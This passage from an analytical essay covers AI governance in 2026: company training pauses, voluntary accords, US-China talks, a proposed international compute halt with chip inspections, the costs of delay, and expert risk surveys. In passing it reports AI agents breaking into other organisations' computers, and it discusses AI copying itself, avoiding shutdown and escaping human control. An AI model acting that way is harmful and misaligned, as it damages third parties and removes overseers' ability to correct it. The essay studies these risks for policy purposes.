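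In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in one stage of training for models it planned to release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company's largest planned training run also stayed on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and within a week the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In late September the Associated Press reported a broader pause in training OpenAI's latest models, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

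OpenAI lost weeks of training and a product launch by taking these steps. But its agents had been breaking into other people's computers, so it had ordinary commercial and legal reasons to stop. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop when its systems misbehave in public, but much weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that hasn't appeared yet. Outsiders mostly had to rely on OpenAI's statements that it had paused.

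On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The Indian Express reports that Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Nvidia sells AI chips and would lose orders in a slowdown.

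Later that month, six companies, including Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. None of these commitments required them to slow down. An auditor could be a real check, but the accord has no legal force, so a company could ignore its auditor's findings.

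The promise about evaluators has led to more action. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions in a few defined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

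Trade secrets limit the check further. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to hide. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions in METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help its rivals, is reasonable, but it would apply to almost any evidence that a company had slowed down.

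### Six weeks

Anthropic gave up more in November, when it delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until January and suspended the general release of new frontier models. Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay, which makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses.

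The slowdown isn't a complete stop. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller experiments continue and will recover some of the lost time. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected serious harm, though share prices also move for other reasons. Google had released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

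Anthropic also stopped using each new frontier model for research on its successors during the model's first 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. If that is right, Amodei is willing to accept a delay at least four times as long when it also binds his rivals. A company in a trust dilemma would behave this way, though he could also be asking for more than he expects to get.

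Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence may surpass people and raising the limit as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring a model's ability partly by how well it predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which would make a common limit hard to check. According to UA.News, OpenAI didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

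Even companies that trusted each other might be unable to slow down together, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product could count as a cartel. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether such an agreement would be legal. A law requiring companies to hold back would remove that problem and bind those that hadn't agreed, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies.

### What the governments put in writing

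After Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. Still, if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack by the US government. Neither side had to give up any military or commercial advantage, which probably made the channel easy to agree on.

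On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. By contrast, the White House put in writing Xi's 2024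 agreement with President Biden that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

A signed version of the Shenzhen understanding would also be hard to check. An inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an army could remove that step with a software update when a war starts. Approval can become a formality too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

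Neither government has agreed to develop AI more slowly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). When Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China after the meeting, he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI) (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The next opportunity for a written agreement is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi plans to attend (AiF, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*).

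### Counting chips

Governments that wanted to go further would need a way to detect cheating. The most detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last decades. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that if both countries paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, so the plan has to cover everyone.

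It would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). Developers could not use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and would need approval and monitoring for anything above 10²². DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model, so the ban would have covered a model that anyone could download in January 2025.

Inspectors would enforce this by tracking AI chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. An H100 working efficiently performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives the following times.

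| Chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 3 hours |

The operator of a large data centre could break the ban in an afternoon, so yearly visits would be useless there. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring devices for the chips. The agreement would still allow old models to run, so inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were running an old model or training a new one.

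Secret projects are the bigger problem. A thousand chips would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, so satellites probably wouldn't detect them. Scher and colleagues propose looking for hidden chips through sales records, power use, spies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They think governments must find existing chips as well as track new ones, because each side would assume that the other was hiding some. Even a good search could miss a thousand chips among millions. At first this might not matter much, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be far weaker than the best models of 2026.

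It would matter more as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the computation for a model that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 10²² in

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

Sixteen chips could then train it in a week, without anyone's permission. The plan therefore also bans research that would advance general AI, but allows work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

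In November 2025 they believed the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but saw no political will to do so. They wanted a halt before AI could substantially automate its own development, because after that, inspectors would have to control how people used existing models as well as the training of new ones. By Anthropic's count, Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026, so the inspectors' job would probably be harder now.

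### Missiles and germs

Two Cold War treaties suggest which parts of such a plan might work. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, with inspectors from the other side watching. The Soviet Union could still build a longer-range missile whose first stage looked like that of a banned one, so American inspectors stationed at the factory gate in Votkinsk could X-ray containers leaving the plant. The inspections ended in 2001. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

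The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow didn't admit the truth until 1992. Inspections might not have caught the programme, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. Western governments learned much of what they knew about the programme from a scientist who defected in 1989. His case supports relying on whistleblowers, although he came forward 17 years after the treaty.

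AI chips are more like missiles, since factories make them and inspectors can count them. Research on algorithms is more like work on germs, because a small team can do it in an ordinary building and much of it also has harmless uses. A limit on training might therefore hold for some years even as people broke the ban on research, but each breach would shorten the time the limit stayed useful.

The missile treaty was also easier to accept because both sides kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. A halt on superintelligence would require giving up the one thing that Trump thinks will decide who wins.

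### An authority strong enough to stop everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers what would follow if no such treaty were enough. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. For example, if anyone could have built an atomic bomb from household materials, cities might not have survived the 20th century.

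Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably prevent every crime, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that some would use a "black ball", a technology that could devastate civilisation, even if it destroyed everyone. Some black balls would let one person or a small group cause the devastation. Others would give powerful states an incentive to cause it. For example, a weapon might reward the state that struck first. Bostrom's remedies are extremely effective policing for individuals and strong global governance for states. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones that AI monitors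 continuously.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should build this system, and he acknowledges that it could help a tyrant. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that fear of catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government that nobody could later remove. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2021), criticise the hypothesis for its technological determinism. If governments could watch everyone on Earth, it's hard to see why they couldn't stop a few laboratories from developing the dangerous technology in the first place.

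That objection is strong for AI as long as training requires large numbers of specialised chips, because governments could then watch only data centres and some tens of thousands of researchers. If algorithms improved until an ordinary computer was enough, enforcing the limit would mean watching everyone who owned one. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case. So an early agreement could need much less surveillance than a late one.

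But even a narrow agreement would concentrate power. Under the plan, the United States and China would be the initial members of the council governing the agreement. They could refuse to let a third country build an AI system that threatened their dominance, and call the refusal a safety measure. They could also keep the restrictions long after the danger had passed, or run a secret joint project to build what they denied to everyone else. If such a project succeeded, the council meant to prevent a catastrophe could lock in its own values.

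Scher and colleagues reply that the danger is greater without an agreement, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. This is persuasive if superintelligence is coming soon and its makers can control it. A reader who thinks superintelligence is decades away would have to accept the surveillance now to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The reply also depends on the council not building superintelligence itself, so inspectors would have to watch the council's members at least as closely as everyone else.

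The same worry applies to rules within one country. Brivael Le Pogam, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Freedom Bunker, complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off. He also thinks, like some of the sceptics, that the rules would favour the largest companies. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he leaves regulators to decide where that line is. An agency that can only delay a model is much less dangerous than one that can also choose who gets to build it. The danger would be smaller still if courts reviewed the agency's decisions and its powers expired unless legislators renewed them, though a government that controlled the courts could ignore both limits.

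### What delay would cost

Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. Another reason, according to Pachocki (quoted in Willison 2026), is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI, though he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be too hard to defend against however good the defender's AI is.

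Axios reports that roughly 40% of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a sudden halt to AI development could also wipe out many people's savings. A pause can also increase the danger later. If companies stopped training models but factories kept making chips, the first training run after the pause could be much larger than the last one before it.

The largest cost might be in medicine. About 60 million people die each year, out of a population of a little over 8 billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then cost about 30 million lives. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would save more lives than it cost, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than

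30 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.37 percentage points.

Someone who thinks the total risk is 10% might expect a year of careful work to reduce it enough to justify the delay, but someone who thinks it is 0.1% can't, and should regard the delay as a disaster. This reasoning also depends on the year making AI safer. If one company stopped and a less careful rival took its place, people would suffer the harms of the delay without the added safety.

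Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that included every relevant developer. Such a pause would address Amodei's worry about authoritarian states but not his wish for AI's benefits. If he still wouldn't favour it, distrust isn't the only reason Anthropic stays in the race, and better inspections alone wouldn't get it to stop.

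## How experts and experiments rate the arguments

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends largely on the size of the risk, and informed people's estimates of the risk differ widely. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 such people, half worried and half sceptical, to debate for eight weeks and see whether their estimates would converge.

The worried participants all specialised in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They explained their reasoning to each other and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'.

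One of the most useful questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, gather resources and avoid shutdown. They expected that learning the answer would narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between them by only about one point.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a collapse in population or very low well-being, the sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Nobody can forecast a thousand years ahead accurately, but the answers suggest that these sceptics thought AI could be harmful and mostly doubted that it could do something so terrible so soon.

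If both sides had already heard each other's best arguments, hearing them again for eight weeks would change little, even among reasonable people. Their continued disagreement therefore doesn't show that they were stubborn.

### Where the disagreement lies

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find the source of the disagreement without bringing the opponents together. They used language models to identify the premises in what guests said about AI across 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American interview programme. Each premise was a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement. The models also supplied premises that guests had left unstated.

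Yann LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually, that breakthroughs will spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block attempts to manipulate them, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replies that nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. He compares the task to keeping the most complicated program ever written free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a fatal mistake.

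The two men agree that extinction would be bad. Koçak and colleagues traced their dispute to three questions: whether AI will improve slowly enough for safeguards to keep up, whether a large number of well-behaved AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies is evidence about failures that nobody survives.

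The same pattern appeared across 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In the pairs that conflicted, about 40% of the fundamental disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values. Given how often guests stated facts, one would expect about twice that share of disagreements to concern current facts.

If this is right, evidence could settle more of the debate than its tone suggests. But all those pairs come from only 193 conclusions, reached by guests whom one host invited. Two human reviewers found almost nothing wrong with a sample of the extracted arguments, but language models classified which disagreements were fundamental.

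The analysis would also tend to miss one kind of disagreement about values. Two people might agree that AI carries a 2% risk of extinction, and agree about what could go wrong, but only one of them might accept that risk in return for cures for cancer and dementia. Comparing their estimates of the risk would not reveal this disagreement.

### Rating the arguments separately

In 2024, AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers, listed ten arguments that AI is an existential risk and asked readers whether they found each one compelling. Some concerned familiar dangers, such as capable systems with the wrong goals, catastrophic weapons, and competition that nobody controls. Another was that people have incompatible aims. A utilitarian and a devout Christian might agree about hospitals today, but each might be horrified by the world the other would build with unlimited power.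 The last argument was that many experts are worried.

Readers of an online forum also voted on the list, and one of them was surprised that expert opinion did worst. Others replied that the experts presumably had reasons, and that a reader who had already weighed those reasons would count them twice if she also counted the experts' opinion. They also noted that AI researchers had mostly dismissed the danger a few years earlier. These are good replies for a reader who can judge the arguments herself, but expert opinion may still be the best evidence for one who can't.

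The bigger problem was that "compelling" in the question could describe either a sound argument for a small risk or a shaky argument for an enormous one. One reader suggested asking instead what probability of catastrophe each argument would justify if it were the only one you had heard. That is clearer, but anyone reading a list of ten arguments would have to disregard the other nine to answer it.

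Asking how many percentage points an argument adds doesn't work either. Suppose an argument doubles the odds of catastrophe. Someone who starts at 50% moves to 67%, a rise of 17 points, while someone who starts at 1% moves to about 2%. Both respond to the argument in the same way, but the first would rate it 17 times as highly. Asking for the factor by which the odds change would solve this problem, but nobody could multiply the ten factors, because the arguments rely on overlapping evidence.

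Readers can rate the arguments low and still be worried about AI. One said he was worried but thought none of the ten arguments explained why very well.

### Different questions, different answers

Surveys reach many more people than these experiments, but their results can look contradictory. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading venues. Its latest published round dates from December 2024. The subtitle of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes their view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and they report the results in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) questioned 111 people with graduate training or work experience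 in machine learning.

Two surveys from 2026 took the same approach with other groups or newer questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) surveys people who work on American national security. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 7 November 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. This appears to be the survey that the online publication Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the Cybernews survey in detail.

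| Source | Date of survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or something similar? | Half said 5% or more |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 2024 | More than 4,000 AI researchers | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% gave priority to existential risk |
| Field | Published January 2025 | 111 AI specialists | Do people generally overstate catastrophic risks from advanced AI? | 43% agreed |
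| Institute for Security and Technology | 2026 | 111 national security practitioners | How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050? | 40% said 5% or more |
| Playtech | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | What is the biggest risk from AI in the next ten years? | 38% said misuse, 28% structural effects on society, 20% misalignment |

The first two rows are compatible. A researcher can think AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about disinformation, which she sees every day. The 3% figure is good evidence that most researchers didn't treat extinction as their main concern in 2024, but weak evidence of how likely they thought it was.

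O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they think asking for the probability of a catastrophe hides how varied researchers' views are. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that the respondents came from more than 90 countries. About four in ten respondents said developers shouldn't build AI as quickly as possible, and 29% said they should, according to Tech Brew (2025).

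Respondents' apparent level of concern can depend on the question, even within a single survey. In Field's survey, 43% thought people overstated catastrophic risks, but 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, but quoting only one figure would give a partial picture.

Answers to AI Impacts' 2023 survey depended on how the questions were worded. Respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A different group, asked about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI, gave a median of 10%, even though a catastrophe with one particular cause can't be more likely than the catastrophe from any cause. Perhaps mentioning control made it easier to picture. Similarly, the median forecast for when machines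 could do every task better than people was 2047, but the median for when every occupation could be fully automated was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

About two-thirds of respondents to the 2023 survey thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

Survey results can also be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the probability of the scenario. But an expert who was certain that progress would be slow would also have answered 23% if they expected that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute corrected its report after a critic complained.

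The national security survey also distinguishes losing control of AI from an AI catastrophe, which people often confuse. A third of the respondents expected AI to operate irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*. Yet 60% of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills ten million people by 2050 below 5%. Some people may expect AI to escape control without killing anyone.

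The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* notes that many respondents were serving in the US government. The respondents aren't specialists in how AI systems behave, so their forecasts add little to those of AI researchers. Their beliefs are more useful as a guide to what governments may do.

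In the Cybernews survey, 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow frontier development, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The first two groups add up to 55%, but with only 103 respondents, the margin of error would be about ten points even if Cybernews had chosen them at random, so the true share could be below half. Only a fifth named misalignment as the biggest risk, so at least a third of all respondents wanted to slow or suspend development but put another danger first. Nearly half expected AI's long-term effects to be good.

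The 20% who chose misalignment also shouldn't be compared with the 3% who named existential risk in 2024. Unlike the London team, Cybernews gave respondents categories to choose from. Misalignment also doesn't necessarily threaten humanity's existence, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two surveys. Any of these could explain much of the increase.

The public's answers look much like the researchers'. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 American adults in September 2026, 55% said that slowing AI development would be good and 13% that it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent*. In a poll of six countries for Politico that month, between 55% and 65% of people saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity (Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*). That range includes the 12%, on average,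 who think humanity will almost certainly be destroyed. In the Politico poll, more of Donald Trump's voters supported a pause than opposed one, by 44% to 40%, yet nearly half said the United States shouldn't fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

### Who answers

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He objected that many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear an AI catastrophe, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. For some questions, respondents had to suppose that machines would eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

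If others refused for the same reason, the results would exaggerate how worried researchers are. Suppose a fifth of researchers are worried, and 20% of them answer the survey but only 10% of the rest do. Then a third of the replies will come from worried researchers. Nobody knows whether the real bias is this large. But the survey may also miss the most worried people, because someone who thinks AI will kill everyone has a good reason not to become an AI researcher.

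Surveying AI safety specialists instead would introduce the opposite bias, because people who think powerful AI is a century away are unlikely to spend their careers on controlling it or to attend conferences about human extinction.

Field examined whether scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it.) People who knew the term better were somewhat less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some sceptics may not know the research. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

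The economist Philip Trammell has pointed out another reason why people who know an argument well might be more likely to believe it. People who find a long argument unconvincing tend to stop reading it. If 1,000 people start a ten-step argument, and at each step a fifth of those still reading reject it and stop, about 107 will finish. A survey of those who finished would find that they all believe it, even though nearly nine in ten of those who started rejected it.

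Agreement among the people who stayed is weak evidence for the argument. Their peers' leaving doesn't show that the argument is bad, since those who left may have misunderstood it. A better test would have people read the argument whether or not they found it promising.

In a small study by Field, participants rated nine statements about AI, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the technologist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Readers found Russell's the most convincing, but none of the passages changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount.

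Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate effects. A passage that takes less than five minutes to read is also a poor test of an argument with many steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project was a better test, but it deliberately recruited people who already disagreed. A proper test would start with people who had no firm opinion, give half of them the full arguments and the objections, and then compare the two groups' opinions.

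### Combining the arguments

Even someone who has settled on a probability for each argument still has to combine them. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from loss of control, and the same from misuse, from war between rivals and from a permanent tyranny. If these four risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

But all four might depend on the same premise, such as AI becoming extremely powerful before people learn to manage it. Say she gives that premise a 20% chance, and thinks that if it is true, each catastrophe has an independent 50% chance of happening. If it is false, none of them will happen. Each risk on its own is still 10%, but the chance of at least one is now

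0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 19%.

With these four figures, the total could therefore be anywhere from 10%, if the catastrophes always happened together, to 40%, if no two ever did. Treating AI Impacts' ten arguments as independent would be especially misleading, because several concern different routes to the same disaster. At 10% each, the ten would appear to give a total risk of 65%.

The connection between the risks also affects which question is most useful to answer. If the risks were independent, ruling out misuse would cut the total from 34% to 27%. If they all depend on a shared premise, ruling out misuse would cut it only from about 19% to 17.5%. Disproving the premise would remove all four risks, while proving it would raise the total to 94%. She should therefore investigate the premise as fully as she can before refining her estimate of any one catastrophe.

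People can make the opposite mistake with a chain of premises that must all be true. Suppose an argument has five premises and a sceptic thinks each is 60% likely. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That is correct only if learning that one premise is true would not change his estimates for the others.

Now suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control. If it is, each premise is 90% likely, and if it isn't, each is only 30% likely. Every premise is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is

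0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 30%.

The sceptic's answer was too low by a factor of almost four. Carlsmith tried to avoid this error in his six-step estimate by judging each claim on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. That is the right method, but people using it must imagine learning several surprising things and revise their other beliefs accordingly. In this example, someone who learns that the first four premises are true should think the fifth is 89% likely, not 60%.
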